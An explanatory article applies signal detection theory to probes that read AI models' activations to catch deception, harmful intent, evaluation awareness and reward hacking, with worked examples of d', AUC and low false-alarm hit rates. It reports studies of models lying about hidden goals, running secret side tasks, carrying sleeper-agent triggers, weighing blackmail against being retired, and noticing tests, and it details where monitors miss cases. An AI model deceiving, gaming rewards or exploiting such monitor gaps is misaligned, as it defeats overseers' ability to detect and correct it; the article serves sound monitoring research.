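# Signal detection theory as a way to judge internal monitors of AI models

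## What is an internal monitor, and how does signal detection theory describe it?

An internal monitor reads the numbers an AI model computes while processing text, and gives a score or raises an alarm when those numbers suggest something unsafe, such as the model deceiving its user or the user seeking help with a cyberattack. Signal detection theory, which draws on statistics and psychology, describes detectors that must decide "yes" or "no" from uncertain evidence. It traces a detector's errors to two separate causes: how well the evidence distinguishes "yes" cases from "no" cases, and how much evidence the detector needs before it raises an alarm.

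Most oversight of AI models still relies on their answers and written reasoning. This works only to the extent that models write their reasoning down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

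So developers have turned to the model's internals. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that use internal readings, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, according to Lindsey. A monitor can be unreliable because it misses too much or because it raises too many false alarms. The remedy depends on whether the monitor is poor at telling the two kinds of case apart or its threshold for raising an alarm is badly set.

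### From activations to a score

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called its activations. Each list is usually thousands of numbers long, and a prompt of 500 tokens yields 500 lists per layer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, compares activations to neural activity in the brain. They are alike at least in that nobody can understand them just by looking.

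A probe is a small classifier that reduces these lists to one number. Running it takes very little extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway. Most probes are linear. To build a linear probe, researchers collect contrasting examples and find the direction in which their activations differ. The probe then measures how far each new activation lies along that direction and combines the measurements over the tokens.

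*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts as its examples. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one reads like a request from somebody who wants help and the other refers openly to a benchmark or a test. The two prompts match in style, length and topic. If the test prompts were also longer, a probe that measured only length would appear to detect evaluation awareness, the model's internal recognition that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) guarded against this by comparing its probes with crude classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens.

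The simplest way to find the direction is difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of the harmless examples from that of the unsafe ones and scales the result to length one. "Unsafe" here means only that an example has the property the probe is meant to detect, which may be something like evaluation awareness that doesn't require any misbehavior. Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands. If the unsafe examples average (4, 3) and the harmless ones (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). To project a new token's activation onto this direction, the probe multiplies the numbers pairwise and adds the products, so a token with the activation (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

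Logistic regression is the other common method. It searches for weights *w* and an offset *b* such that σ(*w·x* + *b*) is near 1 for unsafe examples and near 0 for harmless ones, where *x* is the activation and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Unlike difference of means, which uses only the two groups' averages, logistic regression also uses how individual examples vary around those averages. It can therefore separate the groups better, but it can also more easily fit chance patterns in the training set.

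Researchers often try both. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested ten linear probes on a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give some trait in order to study it. Four of the probes were differences of means between test prompts and ordinary ones. The other six were built from sentences in transcripts, with one mean-based direction and one trained classifier for each of three ways of labelling the sentences. The positive examples were the first sentences in which a model wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The negative examples were sentences of the same length and format from transcripts without any such remark. No prompt contributed sentences to both the training and the test set.

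A monitor that scores each token in a prompt has to combine those scores into one. The basic linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) takes their mean. Say three tokens score 2, 0.5 and −1. The mean is 0.5 and the maximum is 2, so with an alarm threshold of 1, only the maximum would raise an alarm. The gap can be much wider in long prompts, because one harmful paragraph among a hundred harmless pages barely changes the mean. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that existing probes performed poorly on long prompts, and one of their remedies was a probe that picks out the highest-scoring tokens. Other probes use only one token, typically the last.

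Researchers often choose which layer to probe by trying them all. For each of six training datasets, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* fitted a probe at each of a model's 80 layers and kept the best one.

A probe can work without identifying the one place where a model represents harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) recovered a direction for harmful intent in 12 models, and 100 labelled examples of each kind were enough to fit it. But the direction depended on how the experimenters extracted the activations. At the same layer, reading the last token and taking the maximum over tokens gave directions almost at right angles to each other, and removing the first direction left the second essentially intact. A probe's score is evidence that correlates with harmful intent in the examples tested, which is all that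 signal detection theory requires.

### What the monitors are for

Published monitors mostly aim at deception, harmful intent or evaluation awareness.

Deception is hard to define because the word usually implies an intention. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a narrower category, statements that the model believes to be false. One of its test cases shows why it could be useful to look inside a model for these. Two model organisms both deny having a certain hidden goal, but only one of them is lying. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so a reader can't tell which denial is the lie, and any difference has to be in the activations.

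The same group also monitors agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. After each tool call, they insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compare the probe's score for the answer "Yes." with its score for the answer "No." In one run they show, the result crosses the alarm threshold at the step where the agent starts a secret side task.

The harmful intent that a monitor is built to detect is typically the user's. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These prompts closely resemble common and valuable requests from people who defend computer systems, so the domain has many hard negatives, which are harmless cases that look a lot like unsafe ones. The findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in Gemini.

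Evaluation awareness matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examines a safety test in which Claude Opus 4.6 finds out that an engineer is about to retire it and is having an affair. The test measures whether the model resorts to blackmail. In one transcript it did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a tool that translates activations into text produced the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

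*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied difference of means to simple code examples and found a direction that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task.

### Two heaps of scores and one threshold

A probe run on many harmless cases and many unsafe ones produces two distributions of scores. A good probe gives unsafe cases higher scores on average, but the distributions overlap, so some harmless cases score above some unsafe ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) sets out the vocabulary of signal detection theory, in which the harmless scores are the noise distribution, the unsafe scores are the signal distribution, and the score at which the answer changes from no to yes is the criterion, which engineers call the threshold.

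Each case can then end in one of four ways. An unsafe case is a hit if it falls above the threshold and a miss if it falls below. A harmless case is a false alarm if it falls above the threshold and a correct rejection if it falls below. The hit rate is the share of unsafe cases that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. These two rates are enough to describe all four outcomes, because every unsafe case that isn't a hit is a miss, and every harmless case that isn't a false alarm is a correct rejection.

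Take 200 cases, 100 of them unsafe and 100 harmless. Let the harmless scores follow a bell curve around 0 and the unsafe scores a bell curve of the same width around 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Here is what happens, to the nearest whole case, as the threshold goes up:

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 7 | 31 | 69 |
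| 1 | 84 | 16 | 16 | 84 |
| 1.5 | 69 | 31 | 7 | 93 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 98 |

Every row uses the same probe and the same 200 scores, and only the threshold changes. The means of the two groups of scores are always 2 standard deviations apart, a distance the theory calls d' (d-prime). Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 removes 14 of the 16 false alarms but also 34 hits.

If a better probe moves the centre of the unsafe heap up to 3 and the threshold stays at 2, the monitor gets 84 hits with only 2 false alarms. No threshold on the old probe could achieve both.

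People often confuse these two kinds of change, partly because a single accuracy figure doesn't show the difference. The monitor in the table is right in 148 cases out of 200 whether the threshold is 0 or 2. But at 0 it would overwhelm its operators with false alarms, and at 2 it would miss half the unsafe cases.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found a real example of this, with language models themselves as the detectors. The models had to decide whether a question called for the use of a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini reached almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The two models told the two kinds of question apart about equally well but had different thresholds for calling the tool.

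To see a detector's whole range at once, plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. This is the ROC curve. Each row of the table gives one point on it: a false-alarm rate of 0.50 goes with a hit rate of 0.98, 0.16 goes with 0.84, 0.02 goes with 0.50. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that nothing raises an alarm, and ends at the top right, where everything does. A worthless detector, whose two heaps coincide, follows the straight diagonal between those corners. The better the separation, the more the curve bulges toward the top left. Changing the threshold slides the monitor along its curve, and only a change in the probe or in the cases gives it a different curve. (AUC, the figure that papers on probes quote most often, is the area under this curve.)

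The bell curves made the table easy to compute, but they aren't necessary. Anyone with labelled cases can count hits and false alarms and plot the result. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) notes that, for alerting systems in general, the observed rates still fix a point on the plot when the distributions are unknown. A probe's score is a continuous number, so one batch of labelled cases yields the entire curve. A detector that only answers yes or no gives one point, unless someone can get it to report how confident it is as well. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* describes how each confidence level then serves as a separate threshold.

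### From radar to the psychology laboratory

ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", and the receiver was originally a radar set. A radar receiver constantly picks up random noise, so a person or machine has to decide whether a given blip is an aircraft. Much of the early mathematics came from radar researchers in the 1940s, and in 1954 Peterson, Birdsall and Fox published the full theory as *The theory of signal detectability*.

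Psychologists took up the theory the same year, when Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied it to human vision. In 1966 David Green and Swets published *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, which became the standard text. Psychologists had been dissatisfied with how their field measured the senses. A listener who reports many faint tones may have sharp ears or may just be quick to say yes, and psychologists could not tell which using traditional methods. Signal detection theory solved this problem by measuring the listener's sensitivity separately from their threshold for saying yes. Swets later applied the method to medical diagnosis.

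An engineer can set a probe's threshold directly and change it without affecting the separation, whereas psychologists such as Green and Swets had to infer a listener's threshold from a long series of answers. In detectors that learn, the threshold and the separation are sometimes harder to change independently. When Dong and colleagues trained language models directly on the right answers, the separation improved and the threshold also moved. They could shift the threshold without a significant change in separation, but only by a less direct method. They added a direction to a model's activations to make it readier to act, then trained the original model to imitate the altered copy.

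### When the output is text

Some of the newest tools for reading activations produce text instead of a score. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consists of two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, on the theory that if the activation can be recovered from the text, the text must contain much of the same information. The texts can be wrong in their details, and in May 2026 Anthropic still called the method too expensive to run over every token of a long transcript. By December, the production monitors that Lindsey describes were based on tools that translate activations into text.

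A written explanation becomes a detection only when someone adds a rule that turns it into a yes or a no. The tool then has hits, misses and false alarms like any other detector. To detect evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript, produced an explanation for each, and had a grading model judge whether the explanation referred to a test. They flagged the transcript if at least one of the 50 explanations did. This rule flagged 2 out of 50 transcripts of real coding work. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, which makes them hard negatives, and the researchers took the 4% as a rough noise floor. In signal detection theory, this figure is an estimate of the false-alarm rate, though an uncertain one because it comes from only 50 transcripts.

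The rule also missed cases. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. This is probably because 50 tokens out of several thousand seldom fall on the passage where the model wrote this, but even tokens right next to such a passage yielded explanations with no sign of test awareness.

The researchers call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary. In signal detection theory, the number of flagged tokens is a score from 0 to 50, and the rule sets the threshold at 1. Requiring two flagged tokens could lower the false-alarm rate and the hit rate, but could not raise either.

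## What do d' and AUC measure?

To compare two monitors, researchers need a measure that depends only on the separation between the two score distributions, not on the threshold. The two usual choices are d', which is a distance, and AUC, which is a probability. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, either number determines the other and the hit rate at every false-alarm rate. Without that assumption, neither reliably predicts a monitor's hit rate at the low false-alarm rates it has to run at.

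### Working back from two rates to a distance

The example with two heaps of scores started from known bell curves. An evaluator often has only the counts of hits and false alarms, and has to estimate the distance between the heaps from those counts.

For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, z(p) is the point on the axis that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.5) = 0. Similarly, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) about −1 and z(0.01) about −2.33. Any spreadsheet can compute z and its reverse function, Φ, which turns a point back into a share. For example, Φ(1) is about 0.84.

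Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the two formulas that psychologists use:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The formula for d' works because each rate determines how far the threshold is from one of the two means. If 2.3% of harmless cases score above the threshold, it lies 2 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and z(0.023) is −2. If 50% of unsafe cases score above it, it lies exactly at the unsafe mean, and z(0.5) is 0. Subtracting the first z-value from the second gives the distance between the means, here 2 standard deviations, regardless of where the threshold is. The second formula gives c, which measures only the threshold's position, as its distance from the midpoint between the two means.

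Here is the monitor from the earlier example, whose means are 0 and 2, at two of its thresholds:

| Threshold | Hit rate | z(hit rate) | False-alarm rate | z(false-alarm rate) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.933 | 1.5 | 0.309 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.0 | 0.023 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The midpoint is at 1. A threshold of 0.5 is half a standard deviation below it, so c is −0.5 and the monitor leans toward raising alarms. A threshold of 2 is one standard deviation above it, so c is 1 and the monitor leans toward silence. (Some publications leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning.)

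Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, computed d' (discriminability) and c (response bias) for 13 language models that had to refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones. A refusal counts as an alarm here. They kept the requests the same and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. Average c was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models moved in that direction. Average d' was 2.46 under the answering prompts and 2.25 under prompts that told the model to rely on evidence. Those two shifts are about the same size. The title's claim rests on the shift in c being more consistent, since most other differences in d' between kinds of prompt were not significant and varied in direction from model to model.

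Computing d' takes only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, which makes it convenient for detectors that only answer yes or no. It assumes that the score distributions with and without the signal are both bell curves with the same standard deviation. If either distribution isn't a bell curve, or their standard deviations differ, d' changes with the threshold even though the overlap between the distributions stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that this assumption cannot be tested with yes-or-no answers alone.

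Testing a monitor at two thresholds can show that its d' is not constant. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, includes a linear probe for falsification that caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2% and 18.9% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. These results give d' values of 2.2 and 1.4 for the same probe on the same set of runs. The difference could arise because the two score distributions have different widths, or because the false-alarm rate is measured per turn and the hit rate per run.

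### When a monitor makes no errors of one kind

Suppose a monitor catches 50 of 100 unsafe cases and raises no alarm on 100 harmless ones. Its false-alarm rate is 0, and z(0) is minus infinity because every finite point on a bell curve has some area to its left. So d' is infinite even though the monitor misses half the unsafe cases. A hit rate of 1 causes the same problem because z(1) is plus infinity.

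Unless detection is truly perfect, which is rare, a rate of 0 or 1 means the sample was too small to contain an error. Two corrections are common. The 1/(2N) rule replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases used to calculate the rate, and leaves all other rates alone. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of unsafe and harmless cases, whether or not a rate is extreme. For the monitor above, the log-linear rule gives a false-alarm rate of 0.5/101, or about 0.005, and a d' of 2.58.

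Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the log-linear and 1/(2N) rules by simulating thousands of experiments in which the true d' was known. The log-linear rule was usually closer and always underestimated d', while the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. Both did worse when the threshold was far from the midpoint. For example, with a true d' of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave 0.56 on average. Very strict thresholds, which a safety monitor needs, also increased the bias.

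Neither correction adds any information. If the monitor above had raised no alarm on 1,000 harmless cases instead of 100, its corrected d' would be 3.29 instead of 2.58, even though the monitor is the same. The correction also limits how high d' can go. In *Joint attention supports working memory when gaze cues are reliable and task-relevant*, an experiment on human memory, the highest d' a participant could reach was 3.18 in one condition and 1.93 in another, only because the second had fewer trials. Gupta and Tanwisuth used the log-linear rule and tested three expensive frontier models on just 28 to 30 requests each. If 15 out of 30 requests are unsafe, the highest d' a model can get under that rule is 3.7, even if it makes no mistakes.

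### AUC as the chance of ranking two cases correctly

AUC is the area under the ROC curve, but it is more useful to think of it as the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Hanley and McNeil explained this to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, using diseased and healthy patients, and showed that an older statistical test, the Wilcoxon test, estimates the same probability.

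AUC is easy to compute by hand for a few cases. Suppose three unsafe cases score 3, 2 and 0.5, and three harmless ones score 1, 0.5 and −1, which gives nine pairs of one unsafe and one harmless case. A pair counts as 1 if the unsafe case scores higher, 0.5 if the two tie, and 0 otherwise. The unsafe cases that score 3 and 2 are each higher than all three harmless ones, so they add 3 each. The one that scores 0.5 is higher than one harmless case and ties with another, so it adds 1.5. The total is 7.5 out of 9, an AUC of 0.83. A probe that scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

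The AUC calculation doesn't assume bell curves. It uses only the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale leaves AUC unchanged. This is its main advantage over d', and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* recommends AUC as the measure that requires no assumption about the distributions.

If the heaps do happen to be bell curves of equal width, AUC follows from d' in three steps. Measure scores in standard deviations and put the harmless mean at 0, so that the unsafe mean is at d'. Take the unsafe score minus the harmless score for a random pair. This difference also follows a bell curve, with mean d'. The variances of the two scores are 1 each and they add up, so the difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The unsafe case wins whenever the difference is above 0, which happens with probability

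AUC = Φ(d'/√2)

If a monitor's scores follow normal distributions with equal variance when the signal is present and when it is absent, a d' of 2 gives an AUC of Φ(1.41) = 0.92. Under the same assumption, the hit rate at any false-alarm rate *f* is Φ(d' + z(*f*)). At a false-alarm rate of 1%, z(*f*) is −2.33, so a monitor with a d' of 2 has a hit rate of Φ(−0.33), or 37%.

| d' | AUC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | Hit rate at 0.1% false alarms |
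|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 82% |

Despite its high AUC of 0.92, this monitor misses almost two thirds of the unsafe cases when its false alarm rate is limited to 1%. Raising the AUC by only 0.06, to 0.98, doubles the hit rate at 1% false alarms and more than triples it at 0.1%.

d' can also be computed from AUC, as d' = √2 × z(AUC). *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether language models can tell AI texts from human ones, computes d' this way. This value uses the whole ranking of the texts, so it doesn't depend on where the model puts its threshold. The study reports c separately.

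For real monitors, the table is only a rough guide and can be wrong in either direction. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* has an AUC of 0.979, for which the formula predicts a hit rate of about 71% at a 1% false-alarm rate, but it caught only 18.9%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor for high-stakes requests that combined activations with features of the visible text and had an AUC of 0.957. At thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5% and 10%, it caught 64% and 74% of such requests, with actual false-alarm rates of only 0.7% and 2.3%. The formula predicts hit rates of 48% and 67% at those actual rates, so the monitor did better at low false-alarm rates than its AUC implied, although Gao presents the result as disappointing for such a high AUC.

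### What the average conceals at low false-alarm rates

The area under the curve is also the hit rate averaged over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%. Half the weight in that average goes to false-alarm rates above 50%, where nobody would run a monitor because it would flag most harmless conversations. Only a hundredth goes to rates below 1%, where a monitor of heavy traffic may have to operate.

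Researchers in data privacy ran into this problem some years earlier while studying membership inference attacks, which try to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical attack that identifies one person in a thousand with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. This would be a serious breach of privacy, but the attack's AUC would be barely above 0.5. The paper also tests a simple attack that was right about 60% of the time on a balanced set. That looks stronger, but the attack did no better than chance at any false-alarm rate below 20% and identified nobody at 0.1%.

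One recommendation is to report the hit rate at a fixed, very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and to plot the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On an ordinary axis, all false-alarm rates below 1% fall in the leftmost hundredth of the plot. On a logarithmic axis, the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%, so a reader can see which of two detectors is better at low false-alarm rates.

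The equivalent advice for detectors of misaligned behaviour is to report hit rates at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, with a ROC curve on logarithmic axes. Anthropic's work on probes for "sleeper agents" shows why this is needed. Sleeper agents are models that researchers trained to pursue a dangerous hidden goal when they meet a certain trigger. The probes had AUCs above 99%, but on the headline test their hit rate fell from 97% at 5% false alarms to 89% at 1% and 26% at 0.1%.

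Two monitors with similar AUCs can also perform differently at a given false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with a language model, Kimi K3, that reads an agent's transcript and looks for sabotage. The two kinds of monitor had fairly similar AUCs, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe on the largest agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage had begun than Kimi K3 did.

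*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004), an introduction for radiologists, lists the hit rate at one fixed false-alarm rate among the standard summaries. This measure is noisy. With 1,000 harmless test cases, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means one false alarm, so the threshold depends on the one or two strangest harmless cases, and a different test set could give a very different hit rate.

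Gao gives a formula for the smallest usable number of harmless cases when the threshold is set at the highest harmless score in the sample. That threshold will be too low if the sample happens to contain none of the high-scoring harmless cases that the monitor will meet later. If a share α of all harmless cases score above some level, the chance that *m* independent cases all fall below it is (1 − α)^*m*. Keeping that chance under 5% takes 59 harmless cases for a false-alarm rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. Samples of this size give only 95% confidence in the false-alarm rate, and the hit rate at that threshold may still be very poor. In one of Gao's tests, on agents that operate a web browser, a probe had an AUC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. That was too few to guarantee even a 10% false-alarm rate, so Gao set no threshold.

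### Averaging over the useful part of the curve

Partial AUC measures the area under the curve only up to some false-alarm rate, say 10%, which makes it a compromise between the full AUC and the hit rate at a single point. *LeakBoost* (2026), another paper on membership inference, argues that partial AUC is more stable than a single hit rate. It reports partial AUC and the hit rate at low false-alarm rates as its main results, with the full AUC as a supplement.

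In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues evaluated probes for requests about biological weapons by the area under the curve between false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 10%. They put the false-alarm axis on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They chose this measure because they considered ordinary AUC unreliable at low false-alarm rates and the hit rate at a single false-alarm rate too noisy.

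The average hit rate depends heavily on which false-alarm rates it covers and how they are weighted. For the example monitor with a d' of 2, the average is 0.92 over all false-alarm rates, about 0.59 over rates from 0 to 10%, and about 0.40 over rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. Anyone comparing figures from different papers has to check which area each paper used.

Training a monitor to increase its partial AUC can lower its full AUC. Gao trained a refusal-predicting monitor to maximize the partial AUC for false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its full AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, its hit rate rose from 78% to 81% and it raised fewer false alarms. The test was exploratory and used data Gao had already inspected. The same approach failed with a 5% limit, where the hit rate fell from 72% to 57%.

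### The g-mean and its rival F1

Some monitors answer only yes or no, so they have no scores to rank. For monitors like this that read a model's written reasoning, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI chose the g-mean in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). The g-mean is the square root of the product of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate (the share of harmless cases that raise no alarm). Many publications use its square, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) computes by multiplying the two rates. A monitor that flags everything has a correct-rejection rate of 0, and one that flags nothing has a hit rate of 0, so both score 0 on either measure.

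The usual alternative is F1, which combines the hit rate with precision, the share of alarms that are true. Precision falls when unsafe behaviour becomes rarer, even if the monitor stays the same. *CoT monitorability*, a blog post that explains OpenAI's choice, considers hypothetical models that differ only in how often they misbehave. The hit rate and correct-rejection rate are 99% for each model. F1 is 0.99 for a model that misbehaves 90% of the time and 0.66 for one that misbehaves 1% of the time. (The post gives the second figure as 0.33, but its formula gives 0.66.) Judged by F1, the best-behaved model would look like the hardest to monitor. The g-mean is 0.99 for both. F1 can also be close to 1 for a useless monitor that always raises an alarm, if nearly every case is unsafe.

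That is a good reason to avoid F1 when comparing models that misbehave at different rates. But the g-mean doesn't separate discrimination from threshold, as d' and AUC are meant to. The example monitor has a g-mean of 0.84 with its threshold at 1 and 0.70 with its threshold at 2. In an example from the post, a monitor with a hit rate of 64% and no false alarms gets the same g-mean as one with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The g-mean also changes little with the differences that matter most for a monitor that checks many cases. At a hit rate of 80%, cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the g-mean only from 0.890 to 0.894, although the operators would see a tenth as many false alarms.

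In experiments on written reasoning, researchers often add a cue to the prompt, such as a hint at some answer, and test whether the monitor can tell that the cue influenced the model. A model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway, so nobody knows which individual cases are truly positive. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) follows OpenAI's solution, which is to measure how much more often the hinted answer appears with the cue than without it, and to expect the monitor to flag at least that share. The correct-rejection rate is calculated from prompts without the cue and prompts where the model saw the cue but did not follow it.

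The second group can distort the score. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared subtle nudges with open instructions to follow the nudge. In three settings, the hit rate was 0.46, 0.11 and 0.42 higher with open instructions, but the squared g-mean was only 0.33, 0.01 and 0.34 higher. Models that declined to follow an instruction still mentioned it in their reasoning, so the monitor flagged them, and these flags counted as false alarms. The paper therefore uses the hit rate as its main measure and the squared g-mean as a secondary one.

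### Reasons to keep AUC

AUC is still a sensible measure for studying what a model's activations contain when there is no plan to deploy the probe. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares how well different internal representations separate several types of lie, and uses AUC as its main measure because a threshold would complicate that comparison. It acknowledges that a deployed lie detector needs strict limits on false alarms.

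AUC also uses every score in the test set, so it is much steadier than a hit rate that depends on a few extreme cases. A set of 100 harmless examples is too small to measure the hit rate at 0.1% false alarms, but it can still give an informative AUC. AUC also doesn't change with the base rate. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the common claim that the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the hit rate, is better than AUC when unsafe cases are rare. It traces many misuses of the precision-recall area to that claim. AUC gives every wrongly ordered pair the same weight, whereas the precision-recall area puts more weight on mistakes among the highest scores. A monitor's operator may care more about those mistakes, but the rarity of unsafe cases alone doesn't justify the extra weight.

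AUC suits a team that can review a limited number of cases and always takes the highest-scoring ones, because what it catches depends on the ranking. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends AUC for such decisions when the cutoff is uncertain. If the team knows it will review exactly 50 cases a day, the paper instead suggests using the share of unsafe cases that land in the top 50.

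## What if the two groups of scores differ in spread?

The formulas that turn an AUC into a hit rate assume that harmless and unsafe scores spread equally far around their means. If they don't, two monitors with the same AUC can have very different hit rates at low false-alarm rates. Signal detection theory accounts for this by adding the ratio of the two spreads to the model as a parameter.

### A second number for the spread

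Measure scores so that the harmless cases have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the unsafe cases have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. With the threshold at *t*, the false-alarm rate is Φ(−*t*), so z(false-alarm rate) is −*t*. The hit rate is Φ((*m* − *t*)/*s*), so z(hit rate) is (*m* − *t*)/*s*. Putting the first result into the second gives

z(hit rate) = a + b × z(false-alarm rate)

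where a = *m*/*s* and b = 1/*s*. On any scale, b is the harmless standard deviation divided by the unsafe one. If b is 1, then a is simply d'. Statisticians call this the binormal model, and *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes it as by far the most common parametric model of a ROC curve.

The AUC follows as before from the difference between a random unsafe score and a random harmless one. The difference has mean *m* and variance 1 + *s*², so it is above 0 with probability Φ(*m*/√(1 + *s*²)). Dividing top and bottom by *s* gives

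AUC = Φ(a/√(1 + b²))

Here are three imaginary monitors, named for the spread of their unsafe scores. All three have an AUC of 0.95.

| Monitor | b | a | Unsafe mean | Unsafe standard deviation | Hit rate at 10% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.5 | 1.84 | 3.68 | 2.00 | 88% | 75% | 62% |
| Equal | 1 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 1.00 | 85% | 50% | 22% |
| Narrow | 1.5 | 2.97 | 1.98 | 0.67 | 85% | 30% | 5% |

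At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the three monitors catch similar shares of unsafe cases. At 0.1%, Wide catches about twelve times as many as Narrow, because many of its unsafe scores are higher than almost any harmless score. Narrow makes up the difference in area under the ROC curve at false-alarm rates too high to be useful, such as 20%, where it catches 96% of unsafe cases and Wide catches 92%.

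Spread can matter even when the two groups have the same mean. *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) distinguishes a weak null hypothesis, that the two groups have equal means, from a strong one, that they also have equal spreads. If the means are equal, the monitor has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing. But if its b is 0.5, it catches 12% of unsafe cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where guessing would catch 1%.

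Calculating d' from a single hit rate and false-alarm rate now gives an answer that depends on the threshold:

| Monitor | d' at 10% false alarms | d' at 1% | d' at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 2.48 | 3.00 | 3.38 |
| Equal | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Narrow | 2.32 | 1.80 | 1.42 |

An evaluator who tightened the threshold on Wide would conclude that Wide had become better at telling the cases apart, although its scores had not changed.

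Psychologists therefore use d_a, which divides the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations:

d_a = a × √(2/(1 + b²))

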